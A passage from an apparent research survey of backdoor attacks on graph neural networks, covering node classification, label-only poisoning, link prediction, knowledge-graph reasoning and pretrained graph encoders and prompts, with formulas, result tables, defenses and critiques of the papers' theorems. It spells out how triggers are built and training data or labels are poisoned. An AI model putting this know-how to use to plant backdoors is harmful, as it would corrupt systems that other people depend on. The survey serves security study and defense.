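| Dataset | Random subgraphs | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.9 | 34.6 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 98.2 |
| PubMed | 20.0 | 41.1 | 68.7 | 65.8 | 96.9 |
| Flickr | 0.0 | 48.0 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 99.9 |
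| OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 36.0 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 98.0 |

In every case, the attacked model's clean accuracy stayed within about 1.4 points of an unattacked model's. On a network of 2.4 million products, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time after 28 minutes of training. The attack took 123 seconds on Flickr, while DPGBA took 58.

Removing the importance loss greatly lowered the success rate on both datasets that Zhang, Ma and Dai tested. Replacing the node selection with a random choice lowered it less and made the results vary more between runs. They also added BA-Logic's selection rule to the older attacks. This raised the success rate of Fan and Dai's single-node attack from 35% to 57% on Cora, but UGBA's average success rate and clean accuracy on Flickr and OGB-arxiv are the same to two decimals with and without the rule. Those entries are probably copies of the earlier results, so they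 provide no evidence about the rule.

The attack needs access to a considerable part of the target class. The tester sets aside half of Cora's nodes, which leaves an average of 193 per class, so poisoning 100 nodes means attaching triggers to about half of an average-sized class. The success rate on Cora was 87.1% with 20 poisoned nodes and 65.2% with 10, compared with 51.3% and 15.3% for UGBA.

Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that this form of access is still realistic because registering new accounts and linking them to others is easier than altering existing users' data or a platform's stored labels. Their argument holds where users cannot refuse links. If the target class is "genuine user", the attacker must attach accounts to dozens of real people or own dozens of accounts that the platform has already certified as genuine.

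### Does the theorem explain the failures?

The BA-Logic paper offers a theorem to explain why unimportant triggers fail. For a node $v_i$ with $deg_i$ links and a trigger with importance rate $\gamma$, it states

$$P(f(v_i) = y_t) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{deg_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}\|_2^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is now the number of features, $S$ is the largest absolute value a feature can take, and $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_i}$ are the average feature vectors of the target class and the node's own class. A higher $\gamma$ raises the bound, which would leave more room for the attack.

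A probability is never above 1, so the theorem tells us something only when the right side is below 1. Write $\delta^2$ for the squared difference between the two class averages per feature, in units of $S^2$. The condition becomes

$$deg_i > \frac{2\ln(2d)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\delta^2}$$

Cora has 1,433 features, each 0 or 1, so $2\ln(2d)$ is 15.9. The most favorable case is $\delta = 1$, where every paper in one class contains every listed word and no paper in the other contains any. Even in that case, with $\gamma = 0$, a node needs at least 16 links for the theorem's bound to fall below 1, and the average Cora node has 4. If the class averages differ by 0.1 on every feature, which is still generous, the node needs 1,593 links. Setting $\gamma$ to the 42.4% measured for UGBA raises this to 4,799, more than the number of nodes in Cora. For a node with 4 links, a difference of 0.1 and $\gamma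 = 0$, the upper bound on the probability is 2,809, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The last step of the proof replaces the length of $W(\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i})$ with the norm of the weight matrix $W$ times the length of $\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}$. The replacement can only be larger, so the final bound is tighter than the argument justifies. The proof also assumes that trigger nodes have features drawn from the target class, which excludes the optimized triggers the proof is meant to cover.

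The experiments also measure $\gamma$ with an explainer, while the proof defines it as the share of a node's neighbors that are trigger nodes. Under the proof's definition, a trigger attached by one link to a node with 4 other neighbors has $\gamma = 1/5$ however strong its features are, and BA-Logic's importance loss could not change that. The evidence for the attack therefore comes from its experiments.

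### Changing only the labels

In the opposite setting, the attacker can change labels but not the training graph. Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, consider an attacker who works for a contractor that labels data. The attacker can see the training nodes and mislabel some of them, but cannot edit features or add links, and knows nothing about the victim's model.

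The trigger has to consist of features that some training nodes already have. The attacker scores each feature $j$ by how much higher it runs in the target class than in the training data as a whole:

$$s_j = \bar{x}_{j,t} - \bar{x}_j$$

Here $\bar{x}_{j,t}$ is the feature's average among training nodes of the target class, and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average among all training nodes. A word found in 30% of the target class and 5% of all papers scores 0.25. A word found in 90% and 88% scores 0.02, since it does little to distinguish the class. The trigger consists of the highest-scoring features, by default 5% of the total, or about 72 words on Cora.

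The attacker next adds up these features for every node outside the target class and relabels the nodes with the highest sums as the target class. Relabeling removes training examples in which the words occur in other classes and strengthens the link between the words and the target class. At test time the attacker sets the target node's trigger features to the largest value in the graph.

The table shows results for a two-layer GCN when the attacker relabels 5% of the training nodes. In the row for random features, the attacker picks the trigger's features at random. The last two rows are calculated from the dataset sizes and the 20% share of nodes used for training. Cora_ML is a variant of Cora.

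| | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora_ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, chosen features (%) | 99.8 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 98.3 |
| Success rate, random features (%) | 93.6 | 53.3 | 28.8 | 95.0 |
| Loss of clean accuracy (points) | 2.4 | −1.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| False labels | 27 | 33 | 28 | 197 |
| Genuine training nodes in the target class | 36 | 53 | 39 | 821 |

Dai and Sun argue that so few false labels would pass for ordinary labeling mistakes. But they target the smallest class in each dataset. About four in ten of the nodes labeled as that class are mislabeled on the three smaller datasets, and about one in five on PubMed. An auditor who sampled 20 nodes with that label in Cora would expect to find eight or nine errors. These errors barely affect clean accuracy because the class makes up only 7% of Cora.

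Part of the success of Dai and Sun's trigger may come from features that favor the target class without any poisoning, as with the feature trigger of Xing and colleagues. Dai and Sun did not test the trigger on a clean model, but two of their results show that the false labels contribute. Random features, which have no particular connection to the target class, worked on more than 90% of targets on Cora and PubMed. On Cora_ML, the success rate of the chosen features rose from 37.8% to 91.3% as the share of relabeled nodes rose from 1% to 5%.

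The attacker needs no access to the graph during training, but someone must control the target's features at test time. A labeling contractor who wants to use the backdoor has to own the target account or document, or give the list of trigger features to someone who does.

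## How are link prediction and knowledge graph models backdoored?

In link prediction, the target class for a pair of nodes is either "linked" or "unlinked". Most attackers choose "linked", so that the model predicts a link between two nodes that have none. For example, a shop may choose its recommendations by predicting links between customers and products. A seller could plant a backdoor with fake purchase records and later make the shop recommend their product to chosen customers.

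### Scoring a pair of nodes

The simplest GNN for this task is the graph autoencoder (GAE). It computes a vector $z_i$ for every node with a two-layer GCN and then scores each pair of nodes:

$$p_{ij} = s(z_i^\top z_j), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If $z_i = (1, 2)$ and $z_j = (2, 0.5)$, their dot product is 3 and the estimated probability of a link is 0.95. If $z_j = (-2, 0.5)$, the dot product is −1 and the probability is 0.27. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model predicts a link whenever the dot product is positive. The model is trained on the graph's existing links and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs.

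A trigger node joined to both nodes of a pair changes both vectors in the same way. Take a single round of message passing, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be what the two nodes receive from everything except the trigger node. The trigger node adds $wq$ to each, where $q$ is its features multiplied by the model's weights and $w$ is its path weight. The product becomes

$$(a_i + wq)^\top (a_j + wq) = a_i^\top a_j + w\, q^\top (a_i + a_j) + w^2 \|q\|^2$$

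The last term is never negative, so linking the trigger to both nodes raises the score even in a clean model, unless the trigger's features oppose theirs, just as two people with a friend in common are more likely to know each other. The clean-model baseline is therefore as important here as in graph classification.

### Two injected nodes

Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Link-Backdoor*, inject two new nodes for each trigger and join them to the two nodes of an unlinked pair. They first train a clean model, attach randomly wired triggers to some training pairs and mark those pairs as linked. They then measure how far the model's scores for these pairs are from 1 and use the gradients to adjust the trigger's links and the new nodes' features:

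$$A_g^* = F\left(A_g - \text{sign}(\text{grad}_{A_g})\right)$$

$A_g$ is 1 where the trigger has a link and 0 where it has none, and $F$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a missing link if its gradient is negative, since its value becomes $0 + 1 = 1$, and removes an existing link if its gradient is positive, since its value becomes 0. The attacker sets the features by the same rule and repeats the update at intervals while the backdoored model trains.

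The trigger may have at most five links, but this limit has no effect. Two injected nodes and two existing ones form six pairs, and one of these is the target pair, which leaves only five for the trigger.

The tests used a poisoning rate of 10% on five networks: Cora, Cora_ML, CiteSeer, PubMed and CS, a computer science network of 18,333 nodes. The five victim models all use a GCN to compute the vectors. VGAE adds random noise to GAE's vectors, ARGA and ARVGA train GAE and VGAE against a discriminator, and GIC also uses clusters of similar nodes. Averaged over the 25 combinations of network and model, the attack succeeded on about 83% of pairs. Triggers with random links and features copied from existing nodes succeeded on about 61%, so most of the success did not depend on the gradients.

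GIC was the easiest model to attack on four of the five datasets. The attack succeeded on every pair in Cora_ML, but it also hurt the model's clean performance. In link prediction, this is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a real link scores higher than an unlinked pair. GIC's AUC on Cora_ML fell 18 points from 93.5%, a loss that would probably alert the victim. The average drop over all combinations was about 4 points.

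The AUC can also miss serious damage because it only compares scores with one another. Suppose a clean model gives two unlinked pairs scores of 0.40 and 0.45 and two real links scores of 0.70 and 0.80. If poisoning raises all four by 0.15, the AUC stays at 100%, but the model now predicts a link for every pair. This matters for Link-Backdoor because most of its successes were narrow. On Cora, the successful pairs had an average score of 0.61 with GAE, which corresponds to a product of only 0.46. GIC was the exception, with an average of 0.98. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many untriggered pairs the backdoored models classify as linked, as a share of the total, or how the trigger affects a clean model.

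Using a surrogate model instead of the victim lowered the average success rate by only 2.8 points. The attack cannot hide an existing link.

### One trigger node, and which pairs to poison

Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, use a single node as the trigger instead of a subgraph, and need no gradients or surrogate model. Their attack assumes that every feature is 0 or 1. The attacker counts how many nodes have each feature and sets the rarest features, by default 1% of the total, to 1 in the trigger node. On Cora, that is about 14 words that hardly any paper contains.

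The attacker then scores every unlinked pair by adding up the number of features that the two nodes have:

$$\text{Score}(v_i, v_j) = \|x_i\|_1 + \|x_j\|_1$$

The attacker scores each pair of nodes by adding the number of features each node has, so two papers with 9 and 12 listed words score 21. The pairs with the lowest scores are poisoned, because nodes with few features of their own interfere less with the trigger's features. The attacker connects each poisoned pair to the trigger node and falsely marks the pair as linked. Choosing pairs this way worked clearly better than choosing them at random on CS and on Physics, a network of 34,493 nodes. It made little difference on Cora and CiteSeer, where most nodes have few features anyway.

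The table compares the two attacks on the datasets and models they share. The single-node attack poisoned one pair for every 100 nodes, or 27 pairs on Cora.

| Attack success rate (%) | Link-Backdoor, Cora | Single node, Cora | Link-Backdoor, CiteSeer | Single node, CiteSeer | Link-Backdoor, CS | Single node, CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 81.3 | 99.0 | 82.9 | 99.7 | 50.6 | 98.4 |
| VGAE | 83.2 | 99.1 | 89.6 | 99.9 | 67.3 | 98.6 |
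| ARGA | 92.6 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 63.5 | 97.7 |
| ARVGA | 85.3 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 68.7 | 93.7 |

The AUC changed by at most 1.3 points in these tests. But the comparison favors the single-node attack because Sun and colleagues took the Link-Backdoor figures from the earlier paper, which defines success differently. Zheng and colleagues count only pairs that the clean model classifies correctly, while Sun and colleagues count every triggered pair, including any that a clean model would already have predicted to be linked.

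At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.2% of Cora's node count or about five poisoned pairs, the attack still succeeded on 95.4% of pairs against GAE. Five examples may be enough for the model to learn the rule, but the trigger may also work largely because it gives the two nodes a common neighbor. Sun and colleagues did not test the trigger on a clean model, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. Their figures for CS at rates of 2% and 5% nearly repeat those for CiteSeer, including the changes in AUC, and are probably copying errors.

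A single-node trigger has been described as stealthier than a subgraph trigger, but in training the node links to both members of every poisoned pair. This can give it 54 links on Cora, where the average node has 4, and nearly 700 on Physics.

### Triggers spread over time

Some networks change constantly, such as the emails sent within a company. A dynamic link prediction model takes a sequence of snapshots of the network and predicts the links in the next one. Chen, Xiong and colleagues backdoored these models in *Dyn-Backdoor* (2021), before either of the attacks above. Their trigger is a sequence of small subgraphs, one for each snapshot, and it can make the model predict a link that will not exist or miss one that will.

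A trigger generator with a memory for sequences proposes links for every snapshot. The attacker then uses gradients from the victim's model, or a surrogate, to find the links that affect the prediction most, and keeps only those. The attacker can keep at most $m = t \cdot N \cdot T$ links for $N$ nodes and $T$ snapshots, where $t$ is a share that the attacker sets. In an email network of 167 employees, a share of 5% over ten snapshots would allow 83 links. The generator's loss combines the error on the target link with the error on the rest of the predicted network, and the attacker uses the trigger with the lowest loss.

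The attacker chooses the target pair before training, whereas the single-node trigger is meant to work on any unlinked pair. In the tests, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data and tried to hide 50 links that the clean model predicted with more than 0.9 confidence and create 50 absent links that it predicted with less than 0.1 confidence. The table gives the success rates on the email network when the attacker has the victim's gradients. The success rate for each target is the share of time steps at which the prediction flips.

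| Victim model | Hiding a link (%) | Creating a link (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100 | 99.8 |
| DynAE | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| DynRNN | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| DynAERNN | 63.4 | 72.6 |
| E-LSTM-D | 75.0 | 91.4 |

The paper's summary reports a success rate above 90%, but the attack did not reach that rate on every model. On a larger and sparser email network, it hid links from DynRNN only 45.5% of the time, while a simpler attack that took its trigger from the gradients of one training round reached 97%. Triggers designed on a surrogate model, DynAE, hid links from DDNE 99% of the time but from DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D only about 26% of the time.

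### Defenses for link prediction

Researchers have tested few defenses against these attacks. Zheng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the features of the injected nodes, which lowered the average success rate by 8.3 percentage points. This defense assumes that the victim knows which nodes the attacker added, and a victim who knew that could delete them instead. Chen and colleagues report that Dyn-Backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time against one defense. Sun and colleagues did not test any defenses.

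Neither Link-Backdoor nor the single-node attack has been tested against the defenses that defeated GTA and UGBA in node classification. These defenses remove either links between dissimilar nodes or outliers. The single-node trigger looks vulnerable to both kinds because it consists of the rarest features in the data, and the nodes it attaches to have almost none of them.

A limited search of arXiv found no new backdoor attack on link prediction from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), concerns GNNs for graphs with several types of nodes and links. It argues that existing attacks need too much poisoning on such graphs and that their backdoors don't activate reliably.

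### Facts in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a graph of this kind whose links are facts. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. For example, (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai) records that the Mirai malware launches DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic. An embedding model learns a vector for each entity and relation so that true triples score higher than false ones. One well-known model, TransE, treats the relation as a step from head to tail:

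$$f(h, r, t) = -\|h + r - t\|$$

If $h = (1, 2)$ and $r = (3, 0)$, a tail at $(4, 2)$ gets the highest possible score, 0, and a tail at $(4, 5)$ gets −3. The model can fill gaps in the graph by looking for missing triples with high scores.

Most attacks on these models are ordinary data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) describes attacks in which the attacker picks a triple and alters the training facts to raise or lower its score. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), the attacker lowers the score of a plausible triple by adding or deleting a single fact that shares its head or tail entity. The changed score applies to every query about that triple, so there is no trigger.

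*Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) describes an attack on embeddings trained jointly by several parties. It looks more like a backdoor, but its purpose is to infer whether another participant's data contains a particular triple. A malicious participant alters the tail entity's vector to raise the triple's score, then checks whether further training lowers it again, as it would if another participant had the triple. The attack plants no rule in the model. A limited search of arXiv found no trigger-based attack in this federated setting.

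### Questions as triggers

Few true backdoor attacks on knowledge graphs exist. The clearest examples target models that answer questions requiring several facts, and the trigger is a pattern in the question. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) introduced an early version. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called ROAR, with tests in threat analysis, medicine and general knowledge.

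Suppose an analyst asks how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches DDoS attacks. The model starts from the vectors for BusyBox and DDoS, applies a small network for each relation to estimate where the matching malware lies in the vector space, and combines the two estimates. Another network uses the combined estimate to estimate where the mitigation lies, and the model returns the entities nearest to that location. An attacker could choose "how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox" as the trigger and "reset the credentials" as the target answer, even though resetting credentials does not work against some of this malware. The attacker wants the model to give that answer to every question that contains the trigger. The analyst activates the backdoor by asking such a question, so the attacker does not need to do anything at test time.

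To plant the rule, ROAR's attacker adds false facts to the sources from which the graph is built. The attacker trains a surrogate on the part of the graph they know and adjusts the vectors of entities around the trigger to minimize

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{q \in Q^*} \Delta\left(\psi(q), \phi_{a^*}\right) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{q \notin Q^*} \Delta\left(\psi(q), \phi_{[q]}\right)$$

$Q^*$ is the set of questions with the trigger, $\psi(q)$ is the vector the model computes for question $q$, and $\Delta$ is a distance. The first term pulls triggered questions toward the target answer $a^*$, and the second keeps all other questions near their correct answers $[q]$.

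The attacker can add facts but cannot edit the victim's embeddings, so these vectors are only a target. The attacker scores each possible false fact by how well it fits the adjusted vectors and adds the best ones. To keep each false fact plausible, its relation must already occur between entities of the same two categories. In a threat graph of almost a million facts, adding about 50 to 100 was enough, and adding 200 worked less well.

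ROAR can also add misleading evidence to the question itself, for instance by making malware show an extra symptom that the analyst then includes. This method alone doesn't change the model, so it is closer to a test-time attack than a backdoor. The table gives the share of triggered questions for which the target answer was among the model's top five.

| Question type | No attack (%) | False facts only (%) | False facts and misleading evidence (%) |
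|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability exploited in an attack | 5 | 55 | 71 |
| Mitigation for a vulnerability | 4 | 59 | 72 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2 | 37 | 52 |
| Medical treatment | 10 | 86 | 97 |
| Freebase (general facts) | 0 | 62 | 88 |
| WordNet (word relations) | 0 | 50 | 86 |

Xi and colleagues also tested two ordinary poisoning attacks with the same trigger and number of false facts, and neither exceeded 36%. They attribute the gap to those attacks moving the trigger's entities toward the target answer without considering the questions in which the trigger appears. ROAR reduced performance on other questions by at most about 5 points.

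The attack gets its target answer into the top five more easily than into first place. With false facts alone, the target answer's mean reciprocal rank on medical treatment questions was 0.59, where 1 would mean it always came first. The attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the graph and model. By default, the attacker's surrogate graph contained 70% of the threat graph or 50% of the other graphs, and success fell sharply when the overlap dropped to about 50% for the threat graph or 30% for the others. With a different type of surrogate model, false facts raised the top-five rate for vulnerability questions by 14 points instead of 50.

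Xi and colleagues tried to remove false facts by scoring how well each fact fits the learned vectors and deleting the worst-fitting ones. Increasing the share deleted from 10% to 30% lowered the success rate of the false-facts attack on vulnerability questions by 23 points. Deleting 30% also reduced the model's top-five accuracy on ordinary vulnerability questions from 100% to 72%. One likely reason the filter performs poorly is that it uses the same formula the attacker uses to select false facts, so those facts tend to fit well while many true ones do not.

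The other defense adds misleading evidence to training questions but keeps their correct answers. It weakened the combined attack, especially when training used more misleading evidence than the attacker did. It cannot stop an attacker who only adds false facts.

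## Do backdoors survive when a pretrained graph encoder is reused?

Attackers of link prediction and knowledge graph models usually know what the model is for, but attackers of a pretrained graph encoder may not. The encoder is a GNN that outputs only vectors, so developers can reuse it for many tasks by adding their own classifiers. A backdoor in the encoder could carry over to all of those tasks, and in most published tests it does. It is harder for the attacker to control which class the triggered inputs are assigned to.

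### Pretraining without labels

In contrastive pretraining, the trainer makes two altered copies of a graph, usually by deleting some links and blanking some features at random. The encoder should give each node similar vectors in both copies. If $u_i$ and $u_i'$ are the two vectors of node $i$, a method called GRACE minimizes

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(u_i, u_i')/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(u_i, u_i')/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\text{sim}(u_i, u_k')/\tau}}$$

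where sim is a similarity, such as the cosine, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences. Take $\tau = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 between the node's own two vectors, and similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to two other nodes. The loss is 0.41. If the node's own vectors had a similarity of only 0.3, the loss would be 0.98.

Developers can then fine-tune the encoder on their own labels or use graph prompt learning, which freezes the encoder and trains only a small extra input and a small classifier. GraphPrompt learns a single vector and multiplies every node vector by it, entry by entry, before the readout. For example, a prompt of $(0.5, 2)$ turns the node vector $(2, 1)$ into $(1, 2)$. ProG, also known as All-in-one, learns a small graph of prompt nodes and attaches it to each input graph. Both methods leave the supplier's encoder parameters unchanged, including any that carry a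 backdoor.

An attacker who doesn't know which labels will be used later has to target a location in the vector space. GTA targeted the vectors of known target-class graphs. Without such examples, the attacker can still make the encoder map triggered inputs close together, but the user's classifier determines which class they get.

### Three ways to attack contrastive pretraining

*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three versions of an attack called GCBA. Each version's trigger is one new node linked to the target.

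The first version poisons the unlabeled training graph. The attacker links trigger nodes to 10% of the nodes in the target class, so they must know which nodes belong to it even though the trainer uses no labels. If the trainer makes two copies of the graph and independently deletes each link in each copy with a probability of 30%, the trigger's link survives in both copies 49% of the time and in exactly one copy 42% of the time. When it survives in only one, the loss pulls the node's vector with the trigger toward its vector without the trigger, which is an ordinary target-class vector.

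Zhang, Chen and colleagues expected this second case to be critical, but their test suggests it isn't necessary. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when both copies always kept the trigger, 81.2% when exactly one did, and 7.4% when neither did.

The attacker also optimizes the trigger node's features, which can only be 0 or 1. They start from an existing node's features $\delta_0$ and train a vector $\phi$ that determines which ones to flip:

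$$\delta = \delta_0 + (1 - 2\delta_0) \odot s(\kappa \phi)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ is the function that turned products into link probabilities. Where $s$ is close to 1, an entry flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Raising $\kappa$ during training pushes the values of $s$ toward 0 or 1, and the attacker keeps only the strongest flips.

In the second version, the attacker alters a finished encoder. One loss pulls the vectors of triggered nodes toward those of a few known target-class nodes, and another keeps the vectors of clean nodes close to their original values. In the third version, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and optimizes only the trigger, so a checksum would not detect the attack. Like the trigger node that Chen and colleagues designed for an unmodified GCN, this trigger exploits biases the model already has.

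The table shows results for encoders pretrained with GRACE. The flipping rate is the ASR after excluding nodes that a clean classifier would already put in the target class. Flickr here is a network of 7,575 users, not the larger image network from earlier sections.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping rate, poisoned data (%) | 95.9 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 100 | 97.1 |
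| Flipping rate, altered encoder (%) | 95.8 | 97.2 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Flipping rate, unchanged encoder (%) | 98.3 | 97.1 | 92.3 | 82.6 | 100 |
| Accuracy lost, altered encoder (points) | 8.8 | 5.5 | −3.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Results on DBLP, a citation network, show why the baseline matters. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues poisoned the data with an ordinary node as the trigger, the attack success rate was 88.2% but the flipping rate was zero.

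Altering the encoder lowered clean accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer by 5 to 10 points under all three pretraining methods tested, which a user who knew the published accuracy might notice. The versions that poison data or leave the encoder unchanged hardly affect accuracy but need much more conspicuous triggers. By default, the attacker could flip 30% of the trigger's features when poisoning data and 15% when leaving the encoder unchanged, or about 430 and 215 of Cora's 1,433 words. Flipping 14 words was enough when the encoder was altered.

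The attack on an unchanged encoder also transferred least well to other encoders, because its trigger is fitted to one set of parameters. With an altered encoder, the attack kept at least 80% of its success in 23 of 30 tests where the attacker and victim used different contrastive methods.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried defenses. Deleting links between dissimilar nodes weakened the attacks on finished encoders only when the attacker had changed few features. Against poisoned data, they kept only a random part of the graph. This lowered the attack's success rate at first, but removing more raised it again, probably because the target had also lost ordinary neighbors.

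### Using the trigger's own vector as the target

GCBA's attacker needs examples of the target class. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents CrossBA, an attack without this requirement. The attacker controls pretraining but knows nothing about the later dataset, labels or prompt method.

The trigger $\Delta$ consists of three nodes, all linked to one another, and the attacker joins one of them to a random node of the input graph. The backdoor loss is

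$$\ell_{bdk} = \mathbb{E}_G \left[ -\text{sim}\left(f(G \oplus \Delta), f(\Delta)\right) + \lambda\, \text{sim}\left(f(G \oplus \Delta), f(G)\right) \right]$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $G \oplus \Delta$ is a graph with the trigger attached. The first term pulls the triggered graph toward the vector of the trigger alone, and the second pushes it away from the clean graph. With $\lambda = 1$, a triggered graph with a similarity of 0.3 to the trigger and 0.95 to its clean version has a loss of 0.65. At similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is −0.7.

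Lyu and colleagues use the trigger's own vector as the target because it always lies within the range that the encoder produces. If the attacker optimized a target vector directly, it could drift to extreme values that an anomaly detector would flag. The full objective also includes the ordinary contrastive loss, a penalty for moving clean graphs' vectors, and a penalty for trigger nodes that differ from the node they attach to. The attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger's features and training the encoder.

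They tested encoders on new data distributions, classes, datasets, domains and tasks, with three prompt methods. The success rate was above 87% in every setting. The next table shows one of the harder cases, in which encoders pretrained on Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, were reused to classify papers in Cora. It compares the attack with a version of GCBA that has no target-class examples and aims at a random cluster of pretraining vectors. All figures are in percent.

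| Prompt method and encoder | Accuracy, no attack | CrossBA, accuracy | CrossBA, success | GCBA, accuracy | GCBA, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProG, GAT | 58 | 73 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| ProG, graph transformer | 73 | 73 | 100 | 34 | 0 |
| GraphPrompt, GAT | 68 | 70 | 100 | 68 | 24 |
| GraphPrompt, graph transformer | 71 | 72 | 99 | 57 | 2 |

In the two ProG rows, GCBA's accuracy collapsed and its success rate was either 100% or zero. A model that gives nearly every node the same label would produce both the low accuracy and the extreme success rates, so these rows are better evidence of a broken encoder than of a weak backdoor. In the top row, the backdoored encoder was 15 points more accurate than the clean one. A backdoor shouldn't improve accuracy, so the results of prompt training probably vary a lot between runs.

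CrossBA's success rate also has a narrower meaning than in earlier sections. It is the share of triggered inputs that the user's classifier puts in whatever class it assigns to the trigger's vector. An attacker who wants a fraudulent account to pass as genuine could therefore end up with a trigger that always makes the classifier label accounts as fraudulent.

Lyu and colleagues argue that prompts help backdoors spread because a prompt makes the user's graphs resemble the pretraining graphs. Their theorem bounds the backdoor loss on the user's task by the clean pretraining loss, a constant and two distance terms of the form

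$$\sqrt{8\sqrt{k}\,(k-1)L\mu - 4\bar{s}}$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes in a graph, $L$ limits how fast the encoder's output can change, $\mu$ limits the size of the features, and $\bar{s}$ is an average similarity of at most 1. For a graph with 10 nodes and $L = \mu = 1$, each term is about 15. The loss itself cannot exceed $1 + \lambda$, so with constants like these the bound rules out nothing, and a prompt that lowers it need not lower the loss. In their experiments, changing the number of prompt nodes had little effect on the attack.

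CrossBA was tested against only one defense, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard and random subsampling were excluded because they require training the encoder, which a user of a frozen encoder doesn't do. Despite the defense, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in all five settings.

### Choosing the class after release

A graph foundation model is an encoder pretrained on graphs from several domains, such as citations and shopping, to be reused on a new domain with few labels. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents GFM-BA, an attack on these models that lets the attacker choose the target class after the user has deployed the model.

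The attacker first collects the encoder's vectors for the pretraining nodes and greedily picks several that are far apart, each time adding the vector furthest from those already chosen. For vectors at 0, 1, 5 and 9 on a line, starting from 0, it picks 9 and then 5. Widely spaced vectors are more likely to fall into different classes of the user's task. Luo and colleagues prove a version of this claim by assuming that nodes become steadily sparser away from each class center, which they acknowledge is idealized.

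A generator then takes a target node's features and one of the chosen vectors, and produces features for three linked trigger nodes. It is trained to produce triggers that resemble the target and move it to the chosen vector. Once the model is in use, the attacker tries triggers for different vectors and checks the predictions until a trigger gives the class they want.

GFM-BA does not change the encoder. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a compromised model, but anyone with a copy of a clean encoder and its pretraining graphs could carry out the same attack. This makes GFM-BA more like GCBA's third version than like a backdoor planted in the encoder.

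The table gives success rates in percent for GCOPE, one of the three foundation models they attacked, with five labeled nodes per class for the user's task.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 7 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| CrossBA, any one class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CrossBA, class chosen by attacker | 14.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
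| GFM-BA, any one class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| GFM-BA, class chosen by attacker | 90.4 | 89.1 | 100 | 84.5 | 78.5 |

CrossBA's success rate for a chosen class is exactly its rate for any class divided by the number of classes. Its trigger always leads to one class, so the attack works only if the attacker wanted that class. The gap between the two attacks therefore reflects CrossBA's design rather than a weaker backdoor. GFM-BA's attacker, unlike CrossBA's, can also make several attempts on the live system and see the results. Luo and colleagues suggest publishing dummy papers that cite the target paper and watching public rankings to see the effect, although each failed attempt would leave evidence in the graph.

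Luo and colleagues also found that CrossBA reduced accuracy more than its own paper reports. On MDGPT, another foundation model, accuracy was 11 to 23 points lower with CrossBA's encoder than with the unmodified one. In the CrossBA paper, Lyu and colleagues reported losses of at most 6 points with other prompt methods.

Deleting links between nodes with a similarity below 0.1 cut CrossBA's success rate on Cora with GCOPE from 100% to 52%, because its single fixed trigger cannot resemble nodes from every domain. GFM-BA's rate stayed at 100%. On Photo and Computers, another product network, the same defense raised GFM-BA's rate from 93–94% to 100%, probably by removing ordinary links that had diluted the trigger. The defense worked a little better against GFM-BA on MDGPT, where it cut the success rate on Cora from 100% to 81%.

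### Putting the backdoor in the prompt

An attacker who cannot tamper with an encoder can offer users a ready-made prompt for it. Prompts for language models are often readable text, but a graph prompt is a set of learned numbers or a small artificial graph, so a user can hardly tell what it does. *Krait* attacks prompts in this way. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that *Krait* mainly targets the All-in-one prompting method and doesn't consider users who adjust the prompt or classifier afterwards. It proposes TGPA (trojan graph prompt attack), which covers other prompting methods and users who make such adjustments.

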